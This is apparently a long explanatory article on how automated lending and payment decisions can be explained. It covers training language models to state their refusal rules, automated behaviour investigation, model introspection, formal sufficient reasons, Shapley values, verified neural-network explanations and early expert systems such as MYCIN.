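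Explanation training and behaviour training had very different effects. The first teaches the model to state rules that fit its existing responses, and the second teaches it to respond in ways that fit its stated rules.

To test the explanations, Pres and colleagues gave each stated rule to an outside auditor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote new requests that it predicted the model would refuse. The model refused only 36% of them before explanation training and 92% afterward. After training, it still complied with 99% of the requests that the auditor predicted it would accept. Training therefore made the stated rules better predictors of what the model would refuse, and the model refused harmless requests no more often than before.

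Behaviour training made the model safer but harder to predict from its rules. It cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded on HarmBench, a standard safety test, from 15% to 0.5%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%. The normalised gain from reading the rules fell from −9% to −29%, so the rules misled an observer more than before. Explanation training had raised this gain to 81%. Doing both kinds of training at once gave intermediate results, with a normalised gain of 66% and a success rate for harmful requests of 3.5%.

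One weakness of rewarding consistency is that a model can be perfectly consistent by claiming to refuse everything and doing so. In practice, the models often failed in a subtler way, by drifting towards the rule "be safe", which is too vague for a response to contradict. To counter these problems, Pres and colleagues prompt the model to state what it will refuse, what it will provide and under what conditions. They also use a panel of judges that follow conflicting ethical theories and so tend to disagree about whether a response fits a vague rule. A separate judge penalises refusals that the rule does not call for.

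The training data also have to include cases on both sides of the decision boundary. Qwen3-8B refuses so rarely that its behaviour provided almost no data for testing a rule about refusals. A lender using this method would need many examples of both narrowly approved and narrowly rejected applications.

Since no one knows the true rule behind a chatbot's refusals, Pres and colleagues also tested a case where the correct explanation was known. They trained a model to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own probability of landing heads. For half of the coins, the training data included sequences of flips but not the probability. The model learned to produce realistic sequences for these coins but could not state their probabilities. Explanation training on 40 of them improved its statements about the remaining ten. The fit between the stated probabilities and the model's own flips, where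 1 is perfect, rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model given the true probabilities of the other 90 coins did no better, at 0.62.

For a lender, explanation training is the safer choice because it doesn't change the decisions. Behaviour training would change who gets a loan so that the decisions agreed with the letters. The lender may want this if the letters state its official policy, but it would have to check the effect on defaults and on different groups of applicants. In either case, the method produces a rule for a whole category of requests, so a refused applicant would still need to know which part of the rule applied to them.

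### When the cause could be anything

The training methods of Cheah and Pres both limit what an explanation has to cover, to one inserted phrase in the first case and to rules about refusals in the second. The reason for refusing a loan could be anything in the application. A study published in August 2026 by Karvonen and colleagues comes closer to this situation. Their system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behaviour in language models and investigates its causes in four steps:

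1. *Sample.* The model under study responds 30 times to each of tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with users.
2. *Screen.* A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags anything unexpected.
3. *Investigate.* An AI agent runs between 5 and 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how much more or less often the behaviour occurs.
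4. *Verify.* A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

One investigation concerned a line of code that picks a random number. Its two inputs were named "max" and "min" but were not used as a maximum and a minimum. Gemma 3 27B described the range of results wrongly in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made this error in only 1 of 30, so the names had caused most of the errors. An investigation like this costs one or two dollars.

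Karvonen and colleagues used the results to train models in two ways. In one, they asked a model whether a given edit, such as renaming the inputs in the code, would change its behaviour. Models trained on these yes-or-no questions improved substantially, even on prompts from new sources and on hints, which were not part of the training.

The other approach was to train models to write open-ended explanations of what they had done, with mixed results. A 397-billion-parameter model's accuracy at recognising when a hint had determined its answer rose from 59% to 68%, but an 8-billion-parameter model did not improve. On new cases from CHIVE, the trained explanations helped weak observers predict behaviour but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

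This result should worry lenders most, because a refusal letter is an open-ended explanation, in which the model has to find the cause as well as report it. The better scores in Cheah and in Pres probably overstate how much training could help with loan decisions, where nobody tells the model in advance which factor to consider.

An alternative to asking a model for its reasons is to read its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that do this. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them down into features with short labels. An observer, Claude Opus 4.8, had to predict whether an edit would change a model's behaviour. It did no better with any of the tools than when it read only the conversation. The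 result was the same with observers from OpenAI and Google.

The tools often identified both the cause and the behaviour but not the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output described the cause as leading to the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Similar tools have helped researchers find odd behaviours that were deliberately trained into a model. Such training can leave traces that stand out because they are unrelated to the prompt, whereas the cause of an ordinary decision is usually some detail of the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues did not test tools that alter activations, because altering them is close to running the experiment whose result the observer is meant to predict.

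### Whether a model knows more about itself than an outsider

All this work assumes that asking the model itself has some advantage. Researchers call this possible advantage privileged access, meaning that a model has information about its own workings that an equally informed outsider lacks. If models have it, a lender that uses a separate explainer loses something, but otherwise the explainer could do just as well. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) still lists privileged access as a hypothesis.

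Three studies found evidence that language models can describe or predict their own behaviour better than other models can. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen's behaviour. Qwen then correctly described the effect of removing a hint in 83% of cases, compared with 58% for Llama. Mayne and colleagues found a much smaller advantage for models' own explanations over those written by other models. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested models without further training. They asked models, for example, to name the fifth word of a response they had not yet written, or to predict which side they would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

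Two studies do not support the idea that language models have special access to their own workings. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the results of CHIVE's experiments, each on data about itself and on data about the other. Whichever model the data described, the other model did as well as the model itself. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined earlier experiments that seemed to show introspection and found simpler explanations for the results.

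| Study | What the model had to do | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Describe the effect of removing a hint or changing internal values | Another model with the same training data | Model itself better |
| Mayne and colleagues | Explain a decision so that observers can predict similar ones | Explanations by a model of another family that made the same decision | Model itself slightly better |
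| Naphade and colleagues | Predict its own words and choices | Other models, with no training | Model itself better on average |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Predict whether an edit changes its behaviour | Another model with the same training data | No difference |
| Singh and colleagues | Classify its internal states, or detect tampering with them | A simple program that sees only the input; a misleading prompt | No evidence of privileged access or self-monitoring |

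Part of the disagreement comes from how much the outsider knew. Mayne and Naphade compared each model with others that had never studied its behaviour. A colleague who has read hundreds of a loan officer's decisions will predict the next one better than a stranger, even without access to the officer's thoughts. Similarly, an outsider that had studied the model's past behaviour might have closed the gap in these two studies.

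This cannot explain why Li and Karvonen disagree, since both gave the outsider the same training data and used some of the same models. Their tasks were different, however. A copy of Qwen can predict what happens without a hint by working out its own answer to the question. Singh and colleagues say that a similar result from 2024 could have come from a model simulating itself in this way. CHIVE's questions are about tendencies across many long responses, which a model can hardly simulate before it answers yes or no. This may explain the different results, but it is only a guess.

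Another result from Li and colleagues suggests that other models can share this advantage. Llama 3 8B described internal features of its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, as well as that model did itself, scoring 77.0 out of 100 against 76.2. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 74.1 at best. Li and colleagues suggest that the advantage comes from having similar internal representations. If so, a closely related model may explain the deciding model as well as the deciding model can explain itself.

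Singh and colleagues set a stricter standard for introspection. A model's report must depend on something that the input alone does not reveal, and it must come from a process that represents the model's own states, not just from ordinary processing of the text. Their experiments suggest that earlier tests established neither condition.

One of those tests used prompts that contradict what a model has learned, for example by claiming that the capital of France is Rome. Researchers measured the strength of the learned answer and the prompt's answer inside the model, sorted the results into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time for the learned answer. A simple program that saw only the two key words, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% of the time, so the model's success did not require access to its internal states.

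In another test, researchers altered a model's activations to push it towards a concept and asked whether it detected any interference. Some models often did. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they left the activations alone and instead wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with the concept. The models frequently reported this as interference with their activations too. They could not reliably tell the two apart even when the prompt offered both as possible answers. The models can probably detect that something is unusual, but not identify what it is. Singh and colleagues conclude that these tests have not demonstrated introspection, but they do not conclude that language models are incapable of it.

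A lender can measure the advantage of having its model explain its own decisions without settling what counts as introspection. It can train a second model on a large sample of the first model's decisions, have both models explain the same refusals, and compare how well observers predict the first model's decisions in similar cases from each set of explanations. If the second model's explanations work as well, the lender loses nothing by using them and gains what Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommended, an explaining system separate from the one that decides.

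## Producing an explanation within a time limit

Making a decision takes one calculation on one set of facts, but explaining it usually takes many, because the explanation also depends on what the decision would have been given other facts. If a lender tells an applicant that card balances determined the outcome, it is also making a claim about applications that nobody submitted, such as the same one with lower balances. The scorecard allows only 54 combinations of bands, so a program can try them all almost instantly. A model with 60 yes-or-no inputs allows more than a billion billion combinations, and trying them all at one decision per millisecond would take over 30 million years.

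### Finding a sufficient reason

A sufficient reason shows the problem most clearly, because it makes a claim about every possible value of the factors it leaves out. Let *f* be the model, *x* the applicant's facts and *S* a set of factors. *S* is a sufficient reason for the decision if

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ that agrees with *x* on all the factors in *S*

The full set of facts always meets this condition, so researchers also want the set to be small. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, distinguish a minimal reason, which stops being sufficient if any one fact is dropped, from a minimum reason, which has the fewest facts possible. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) includes minimality in its definition of a reason and notes that one decision can have several such reasons.

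The standard way to find a minimal reason is the deletion method, which *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) applies to neural networks. The method starts with every factor fixed and tries to free them one at a time. If the decision still cannot change, the factor stays free. Otherwise, the method fixes it again as part of the reason. On the scorecard, each test only requires giving every free factor its maximum points and checking whether the total reaches 55.

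| Factor tested | Factors still fixed | Best possible total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Missed payments, balances, account age | 15 + 0 + 20 + 15 = 50 | Leave free |
| Age of oldest account | Missed payments, balances | 15 + 0 + 20 + 15 = 50 | Leave free |
| Missed payments | Balances | 30 + 0 + 20 + 15 = 65 | Keep |
| Card balances | Missed payments | 15 + 25 + 20 + 15 = 75 | Keep |

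The reason for the refusal is therefore the balances and the missed payment. Given those two facts, the lender would have refused the example applicant whatever their income and account history.

If the program had run out of time after the first test, it would have returned three factors: missed payments, balances and account age. That is still a sufficient reason, but longer than necessary. Deletion is therefore an anytime algorithm, which can stop at any moment and return a usable answer that improves with more time. The longer answer could still mislead an applicant, who might conclude that a six-year-old account had counted against them when it had earned full points.

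### Which models are tractable

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares models by how hard it is to answer questions about their decisions. A problem is tractable if some method can solve it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the model and its input. Nobody has found such a method for the problems marked as hard below, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The terms in brackets name the formal classes, and Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup> is believed to be harder than NP or coNP.

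| Question about a decision | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of factors a sufficient reason? | Tractable | Tractable | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | Hard (NP-complete) | Tractable | Harder (Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-complete) |
| What is the fewest factors whose change reverses the decision? | Tractable | Tractable | Hard (NP-complete) |
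| With some factors fixed, how many of the possible cases get approval? | Tractable | Hard (#P-complete) | Hard (#P-complete) |

The smallest reason is easy to find in a linear model because each factor contributes separately to the score. The example applicant is 15 points short of approval. Letting the account age vary could add 0 points, income 10, missed payments 15 and balances 25. A program lets the factors vary in that order and stops before the total possible gain reaches 15, which leaves missed payments and balances as the reason.

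In a decision tree, a program can check a proposed reason by following every branch that the fixed facts allow. Finding the smallest reason is harder because there may be very many sets of facts to check, and *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) confirms that the problem is NP-complete even for trees. A lender that uses a tree should therefore settle for a minimal reason, meaning one from which no factor can be dropped, because finding it takes only one quick check per factor. Reasons that hold only with high probability can be even shorter, and *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives a tractable way to compute them for trees.

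For a neural network, even a single check is hard, because the program must rule out every input that would reverse the decision. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, are also hard to explain, although each tree is easy to explain on its own. These results describe the worst case, and many real networks are easier.

Feature attributions based on Shapley values, the quantity that SHAP estimates, have a similar problem. Let *v*(*S*) be the score the model would be expected to give if it had only the factors in *S*. The Shapley value of factor *i* among *n* factors is

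*φ*<sub>i</sub> = (1/*n*) Σ [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)] / C(*n* − 1, |*S*|)

where the sum covers every set *S* that does not contain *i*, |*S*| is the number of factors in *S*, and C(*n* − 1, |*S*|) is the number of sets of that size. This is the average change in the score when factor *i* becomes known, over all orders in which the factors could become known. The number of sets doubles with each extra factor.

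*Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) gives a shortcut for linear models, in which each Shapley value is the factor's weight times the factor's value if missing factors count as zero. If missing factors take their average instead, the Shapley values for the scorecard are the shortfalls against the average applicant with the sign reversed: −10 for balances, −12 for missed payments, −7 for income and +8 for account age. In 2021 Guy Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that exact values can also be computed efficiently for decision trees if the inputs are independent, but that they remain hard to compute for neural networks.

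The two kinds of explanation can disagree. Income has a Shapley value of −7, yet it is not part of the sufficient reason, because the loan would have been refused at any income. *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (Yu, Farr and colleagues, 2023) cites strong evidence that Shapley values do not measure how much a factor mattered to a decision. On the scorecard, they correctly divide up the score but do not show which factors settled the refusal.

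### Listing several reasons before time runs out

The example applicant has only one minimal sufficient reason. An applicant in the worst band on every factor, with a total of 5 points, has four. Missed payments paired with each of the other three factors give three of these reasons, and balances paired with account age give the fourth. The deletion method would return only one of the four, and which one depends on the order of its tests.

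Yu and colleagues list as many reasons as time allows, then score each factor by the share of reasons that contain it. With the complete list for this applicant, missed payments score 3/4, balances and account age 1/2 each, and income 1/4.

A reversal is a minimal set of factors whose change could overturn the decision. To avoid finding the same reason twice, the algorithm uses the fact that every sufficient reason must share a factor with every reversal. If a reason and a reversal had no factor in common, changing the factors in the reversal could flip the decision even though the reason still held.

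At each step, the algorithm picks a hitting set, which is a set of factors that includes at least one from every reason found so far. It then checks whether changing only those factors could reverse the decision. If so, it has found a reversal. If not, the remaining factors are a sufficient reason, which the algorithm shortens by deletion. This reason must be new because it contains none of the factors in the hitting set, while every earlier reason contains at least one. One possible run for the applicant with 5 points follows.

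| Step | Factors allowed to change | Best total | What the step finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 5 | Reason: missed payments and balances |
| 2 | Missed payments | 35 | Reason: balances and account age |
| 3 | Balances | 30 | Reason: missed payments and account age |
| 4 | Missed payments, balances | 60 | Reversal |
| 5 | Missed payments, account age | 55 | Reversal |
| 6 | Balances, account age | 50 | Reason: missed payments and income |
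| 7 | Balances, account age, income | 60 | Reversal |

After step 7 no new hitting set exists, so the list is complete. A lender that stopped after step 3 would have three valid reasons, but its importance scores would be wrong, with income at zero and the other factors at 2/3 each. If the algorithm stops early, every reason it has listed is still valid, but scores calculated from the incomplete list are only estimates.

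Yu and colleagues tested the approach on boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, using 75 small images and short texts. When the search looked for reversals first, it produced varied reasons and good early estimates. Searching directly for reasons completed the list faster, averaging 3,255 seconds compared with 19,312. Their new version, which starts with reversals and then switches, averaged 3,510 seconds, though individual cases took from 9 seconds to more than eight hours. A lender with a short deadline benefits mainly from the early estimates.

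### Proving reasons for neural networks

With a neural network, each test in the deletion method requires a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no allowed change to the free inputs alters the decision. Researchers usually keep verification manageable by allowing each input to move only slightly from its actual value, which weakens the guarantee considerably. If each fact about the example applicant could change by only 1%, none would move to another band, so the refusal would hold with no facts fixed. The reason would then be empty, and the applicant would learn nothing about the effect of paying off a card.

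Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, made the search faster and its results shorter in three ways:

- They estimate how far each pixel could lower the model's confidence and test the least influential pixels first, which produces shorter reasons.
- They test pixels in large batches and split a batch in half only if the test fails. On the scorecard, this would free income and account age in one test.
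- They check the likeliest alternative answer first, since a test that is going to fail usually fails there.

For a small network that recognises traffic signs, these changes cut the average time from 1,898 to 251 seconds and the average size of a reason from 569 to 356 of the 1,024 pixels. The network has two convolutional layers with four filters each, followed by a layer of 20 units. For a simpler network that recognises handwritten digits, with two hidden layers of 10 units, the time fell from 92 to 28 seconds. The allowed change was 1% for the signs and 5% for the digits. Another search method, QuickXplain, gave almost identical reasons for the signs once the pixels were in a good order, but took 330 seconds.

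Boumazouza and colleagues save more time by replacing exact proofs with cautious estimates. Their method, FAME, calculates an upper limit on how much each pixel could help a rival answer, then frees as many pixels as the model's margin allows. It must add the limits because factors that wouldn't change a decision individually can change it together, as missed payments and balances do for the applicant with 5 points.

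On the same traffic-sign network, FAME took 7.4 seconds on a laptop, compared with 185 for the method of Wu and colleagues, and its reasons were slightly shorter. Adding an exact search afterwards raised the total to 138 seconds without shortening the reasons further. On another network, FAME's reasons were longer than the slower method's, because cautious estimates can keep pixels that an exact proof would free.

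*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) uses the largest network in these studies, with 17.2 million parameters and about 230,000 activations. Activations are the points where the network's response can bend, and they make verification difficult. The paper's algorithm, FaVeX, reuses work from one test in the next. It also divides the pixels into those it has proved irrelevant, those where it has found a change that alters the decision, and those where the verifier ran out of time.

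The table gives averages. The hardware and the sizes of the allowed changes differ, so the times show only the general scale.

| Work | Network | Time per explanation | Pixels in the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Small, traffic signs | 251 seconds | 356 of 1,024 |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | Small, traffic signs | 7.4 seconds | 322 of 1,024 |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | ResNet-2B, photographs of objects | 32 minutes | 548 of 1,024 |
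| De Palma and colleagues | 17.2 million parameters, handwritten digits | 74 minutes | 457 of 784 |

For the largest network, FaVeX found a decision-changing alteration for only 207 of the 457 pixels, and the verifier ran out of time on the rest. Some of the unresolved pixels may not belong in the explanation, so it is valid but not proved minimal. De Palma and colleagues averaged their results over only three images, using a network trained to resist small changes. Explaining the same network's decisions on photographs took 109 minutes per image. Without the separate category for unresolved pixels, an explanation took about four hours for digits and seven for photographs.

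The method cannot yet be applied to language models. Steerling-8B has more than 400 times as many parameters as this network, and the verifier that De Palma and colleagues used handles only simple feedforward networks. They also expect that the method would need substantial changes to work on text, because words cannot vary by small amounts as pixels can.

### Training a second model to explain

An amortised explainer does most of the work in advance. Its developers train it on many cases, and it then predicts the explanation of a new case in a single pass. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, trained such a model to predict Shapley values without first calculating any correct ones. For each training case they pick a random set of factors *S* and compare the predictions with how the deciding model's output changes when those factors become known. Training minimises the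 average of

[*v*(*S*) − *v*(no factors) − sum of the predicted values for *S*]²

With the earlier averages, the scorecard's average score, *v*(no factors), is 61. Knowing the example applicant's balances and missed payment lowers the expected score to 39. If the explainer predicts −8 for the balances and −12 for the missed payment, the predicted change is −20 and the real one is −22, so the squared error is 2² = 4. Jethani and colleagues choose the random sets with weights that guarantee a sufficiently flexible explainer would learn the exact Shapley values, given enough data.

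They also correct the final predictions, because Shapley values must add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average, here 40 − 61 = −21. Suppose the explainer predicts −6 for income and +9 for account age, bringing the total of all four predictions to −17. The correction divides the missing −4 equally among them, giving −9, −13, −7 and +8. The predictions are now closer to the correct values overall, although the one for the missed payment is less accurate.

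On data about incomes, company bankruptcies and news articles, KernelSHAP, a standard sampling method, had to run the model between 1,200 and 2,000 times per case to match the accuracy FastSHAP reached in one pass. But KernelSHAP becomes more accurate with more time, while a trained explainer gives a single fixed answer, with no indication of whether the case is unlike the training data. A lender should regularly recalculate a random sample of explanations with the slow method and record the largest errors as well as the average.

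Later designs are not limited to Shapley values. In *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) train an explainer for signals such as heart recordings. It marks the part of the signal behind a decision and generates a realistic change to the signal that would reverse the decision.

### A payment system with a 200-millisecond limit

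EU rules require banks to complete instant euro payments within ten seconds, which leaves little time to check for money laundering. *KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026) describes a system for this check and sets a stricter limit of 200 milliseconds to score, explain and decide on 99% of payments. The data were 1,562,860 simulated payments, 2,995 of them criminal, between 6,576 accounts over 270 simulated days.

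A slow explainer removed earlier payments and scored the current payment again to find which of them had raised its score the most. A second model learned to predict the results of this search. Over 57 cases, the slow explainer took a median of 575.6 milliseconds, nearly three times the whole time limit, and the second model took a median of 2.38 milliseconds.

Abolfadl found that two measures of agreement between the trained explainer and the slow one were meaningless, because the median case had only one earlier payment to rank. The explainers' five top-ranked payments overlapped by 0.904 on average, where 1 is perfect, but two top-five lists must match when there is only one candidate. The correlation between their full rankings was −0.038, but a rank correlation is undefined for a single payment, and the software recorded those cases as zero.

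The cases had so few candidates because the system gave its highest scores to payments to new recipients, who had almost no history. Abolfadl recommends reporting agreement scores separately for each number of candidates, or including more candidates. The study shows that the trained explainer is fast, but not whether it is accurate. Even perfect agreement would show only that it copies the slow explainer, which needs its own removal tests.

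In a timing test on 2,000 payments, the whole system took a median of 2.71 milliseconds per payment, and 99% of payments took no more than 7.97 milliseconds. It explained only the 98 payments that triggered an alert. It also used a simpler scoring model than the one that detected crime best in the study. Abolfadl did not measure the better model's speed, so the test shows only that the simpler system has time to spare.

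Two other faults could affect any system that explains decisions quickly. Abolfadl converted the scoring model to a portable file format, and the average score changed by less than one part in ten million. But the threshold for an alert was so low that rounding pushed some payments across it, and alerts rose by 12%, from 6,458 to 7,232. An explainer trained on the original model would have been explaining a different model. The system also drafted text for reports to the authorities, and one template produced the claim that an alert rested on "0 related payment(s)". That explanation was based on an overall indicator, not specific payments, so Abolfadl gave such cases separate wording.

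### Choosing when to explain

The table uses KONTOGRAPH's figures to estimate how long each policy takes. Each time is the median time per explanation multiplied by the number of payments, so it is only approximate.

| Policy | Explainer time for 2,000 payments | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Explain every decision immediately | 19 minutes with the slow explainer, 5 seconds with the trained one | Most of the work goes on decisions that nobody will question |
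| Explain only adverse decisions immediately | 56 seconds with the slow explainer, 0.2 seconds with the trained one | No reasons exist for approvals, so nobody can compare a refusal with a similar approval |
| Explain later from a stored record | None at the time of the decision | Staff act without seeing the reasons, and the lender must keep the inputs and the exact version of the model |

KONTOGRAPH explains only alerts and saves each explanation in a tamper-evident log when it makes the decision. If a lender instead generates explanations later by running an updated model on old applications, the explanations will come from a model that did not make the original decisions.

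The deadline then limits the choice of method.

| Deadline | Methods that fit | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 200 milliseconds, as in KONTOGRAPH | Scorecard arithmetic, minimal reasons from a decision tree, trained explainers | Slow searches like KONTOGRAPH's, and proved reasons for neural networks |
| Ten seconds, for an instant payment | Also the slow search, for a single payment | Proved reasons for all but very small networks |
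| Two hours | Also proved reasons for networks of up to about 17 million parameters, against small changes only | A complete list of reasons for some boosted trees |
| 30 days, for a refusal letter | All of the above | Proved reasons for language models, at any deadline |

A lender with 30 days to send the letter has little excuse for relying on a trained explainer alone. The scorecard's specification requires the system to store the reasons before anyone sees the decision, but nothing requires the lender to decide within a second, so it can hold back a refusal for an hour while a slower method runs. If a loan officer needs an explanation immediately, the lender can show the trained explainer's answer, label it provisional, and check it against the slower method before sending the letter.

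## Choosing how deep the explanation goes

A lender with 30 days to send a letter can compute a longer explanation than most applicants would want to read, so it has to choose how much to show. An explanation can be deep in three separate ways, although NIST's chart treated detail as a single quantity. It can name more of the factors behind the decision, explain more fully why those factors matter, or follow the program's actual computation more closely. For instance, a letter could name only the card balances but explain at length why high balances worry lenders.

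### Naming fewer factors

Exact sufficient reasons allow no exceptions, so they are often long. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, imagine an approved loan where six conditions, including citizenship and length of employment, are needed to guarantee the decision. If the explanation names only income and debt, 2% of the applicants who match on both get a different decision. The paper cites psychological research indicating that people can reason about at most four or five interacting factors, so many readers would probably manage better with the shorter explanation.

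A probabilistic sufficient reason is a set of factors *S* for which

Pr[*f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) | *z* agrees with *x* on *S*] ≥ *δ*

Here *x* is the applicant, *z* is a random application, and *δ* is the share of cases in which the lender wants the reason to hold. Setting *δ* to 1 gives an exact sufficient reason. The table shows the share of cases in which each of several explanations for the example applicant's refusal holds, counting every combination of bands equally.

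| Factors named | Combinations that lead to refusal | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 of 54 | 61% |
| Account age | 8 of 18 | 44% |
| Missed payment | 12 of 18 | 67% |
| Card balances | 15 of 18 | 83% |
| Card balances and account age | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| Card balances and missed payment | 6 of 6 | 100% |

The three exceptions to "card balances" are all people with no missed payments, so adding the missed payment to the explanation removes them. The 83% is less impressive than it looks, because the lender refuses 61% of all combinations.

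A longer explanation can be weaker than a shorter one. Adding account age to the balances lowers the share from 83% to 67%, because a six-year-old account counts in the applicant's favour. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) shows that this can happen whenever the explanation concerns a single decision. Naming another factor never lowers the share averaged over all applicants.

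The share also depends on which applications count as likely. Suppose 85% of applicants have no missed payments, 70% earn 40,000 or more, 40% have an account at least five years old and 40% have one between two and five years old. These invented figures fit the average points used earlier for reason codes. If the factors are independent, the lender approves 0.85 × (0.4 + 0.4 × 0.7), or 58%, of applicants with balances above 70%, so the explanation "card balances" holds for only 42% of them instead of 83%. People with high balances may also miss more payments, which would raise the figure. A lender should calculate the share from its own past applications, which reflect such links, and record which applications it used. An explanation that names both the balances and the missed payment holds in 100% of cases, whatever the mix of applicants.

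### How much shorter the reasons become

In principle, an explanation can be much shorter if it only has to hold in almost all cases. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) describes a model with 1,000 yes-or-no factors, in which one factor is worth 1,000 points, each of the others is worth one, and approval requires 1,250. For an applicant who has every factor, a reason that guarantees approval must name 251 of them. The 1,000-point factor alone is enough in more than 99.9999% of cases, if each of the others is equally likely to be present or absent.

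Real models give more mixed results. The table shows the average number of factors in the shortest reasons that Izza and colleagues found.

| Model and data | Holds in 100% of cases | At least 95% | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, spam emails | 7.4 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Decision tree, personal incomes | 6.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Decision diagram, a dataset called "lending" | 8.0 | 7.8 | 7.2 |

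Accepting exceptions in up to a tenth of cases cut the spam explanations by two thirds but barely shortened those for lending, which still named most of the nine available factors. Izza and colleagues also tested naive Bayes classifiers, which, like scorecards, add up a weight for each factor. On mushroom data, the average explanation fell from 10.7 factors to 5.1 and still held in 96.5% of cases. All these percentages were calculated as if every combination of inputs were equally likely, so on real populations they could change as much as the scorecard's did.

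For the decision trees, a quick method took no more than about 0.01 seconds on average to compute a short reason, while finding the shortest reason took up to 18 seconds. For the lending data, the averages were about 1.5 and 25 seconds. The extra time shortened the reasons by at most 0.2 factors on average.

The quick method frees one factor at a time, as the deletion method does for exact reasons, but it can keep more factors than it needs. Suppose the lender wants a reason for the example applicant that holds in at least 80% of combinations. The program frees income, then tries to free the missed payment while the balances and account age are still fixed. Only 67% of the remaining combinations lead to refusal, so it keeps the missed payment. It then keeps the balances and frees the account age, so the final reason contains the missed payment and the balances. The balances alone would have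 been enough, since they lead to refusal in 83% of combinations, but the program didn't find this shorter reason because it tried to free the missed payment before it had freed the account age.

Here a second round of tests would find the shorter reason. For decision trees in general, repeatedly deleting one factor at a time may not be enough, because the program may have to delete several at once. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022) proved in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* that finding a probabilistic reason that can't be shortened any further is computationally hard, whereas deleting one factor at a time is always enough for exact reasons.

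Checking a proposed reason is much easier than finding the shortest one. A lender can fix the named factors, draw the others at random and count how often the decision stays the same. By a standard bound that Subercaseaux and colleagues use, about 26,500 draws are enough to estimate this share to within one percentage point with 99% confidence, however many factors the model has. At one millisecond per decision, this takes under half a minute, even for a neural network. The lender can then state how often its reason holds without knowing whether a shorter one exists.

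A lender can also say more about each factor it names. Koriche and colleagues give the example of a borrower offered an interest rate of 8%. A low debt ratio takes 3 percentage points off the rate, and a short credit history adds 11. From a list of the two factors alone, the borrower could not tell that the low debt ratio had lowered the rate.

### Following the reasons further back

MYCIN, an expert system that Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections. It had several hundred rules, each of which drew a conclusion if certain conditions were true. To check a condition, the program searched for other rules that could establish it, and continued until it reached a fact the doctor had to supply. The rules it used for a patient therefore formed a tree, with the diagnosis at the top and facts about the patient at the bottom.

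Doctors could choose how far to follow the reasoning by using two commands to explore this tree. If MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule that needed the answer. Typing WHY again moved up the tree to the rule that needed the first rule's conclusion. HOW moved down the tree, from a conclusion to the rules and facts that supported it.

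The scorecard could work the same way. If the program asked for the applicant's card balances, WHY would show that it needed them to award points. A second WHY would show that it needed the points for the total, and a third that it needed the total for the decision. Asking HOW about the refusal would lead to the score of 40, then to the four numbers behind it, then to the missed payment in the credit report. But if the applicant asked why the pass mark was 55, the program could not answer, because none of its rules covers how the pass mark was chosen.

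MYCIN had the same limitation. William Clancey studied its rules in the early 1980s and discussed one that advised against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug can permanently stain developing teeth, but the rule did not include this reason, so a doctor who asked for an explanation would see only the age limit. Someone who knew about the staining could decide to ignore the rule in a life-threatening infection, but the explanation gave no basis for that decision.

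William Swartout made this criticism general. A program that explains itself by translating its own rules into English can describe what it does, but cannot justify it. The justification was in the mind of the person who wrote the rules, and the program does not need it to run. Swartout's response, published in 1983, was a system called XPLAIN, which wrote the advice program itself and kept a record of its reasons. It started from two kinds of knowledge:

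- The *domain model* held facts about causes. For the heart drug digitalis, one such fact was that high blood calcium makes dangerous heart rhythms more likely, as digitalis itself does.
- The *domain principles* held general methods, such as reducing the dose of a drug when a patient has a condition that adds to one of its dangers.

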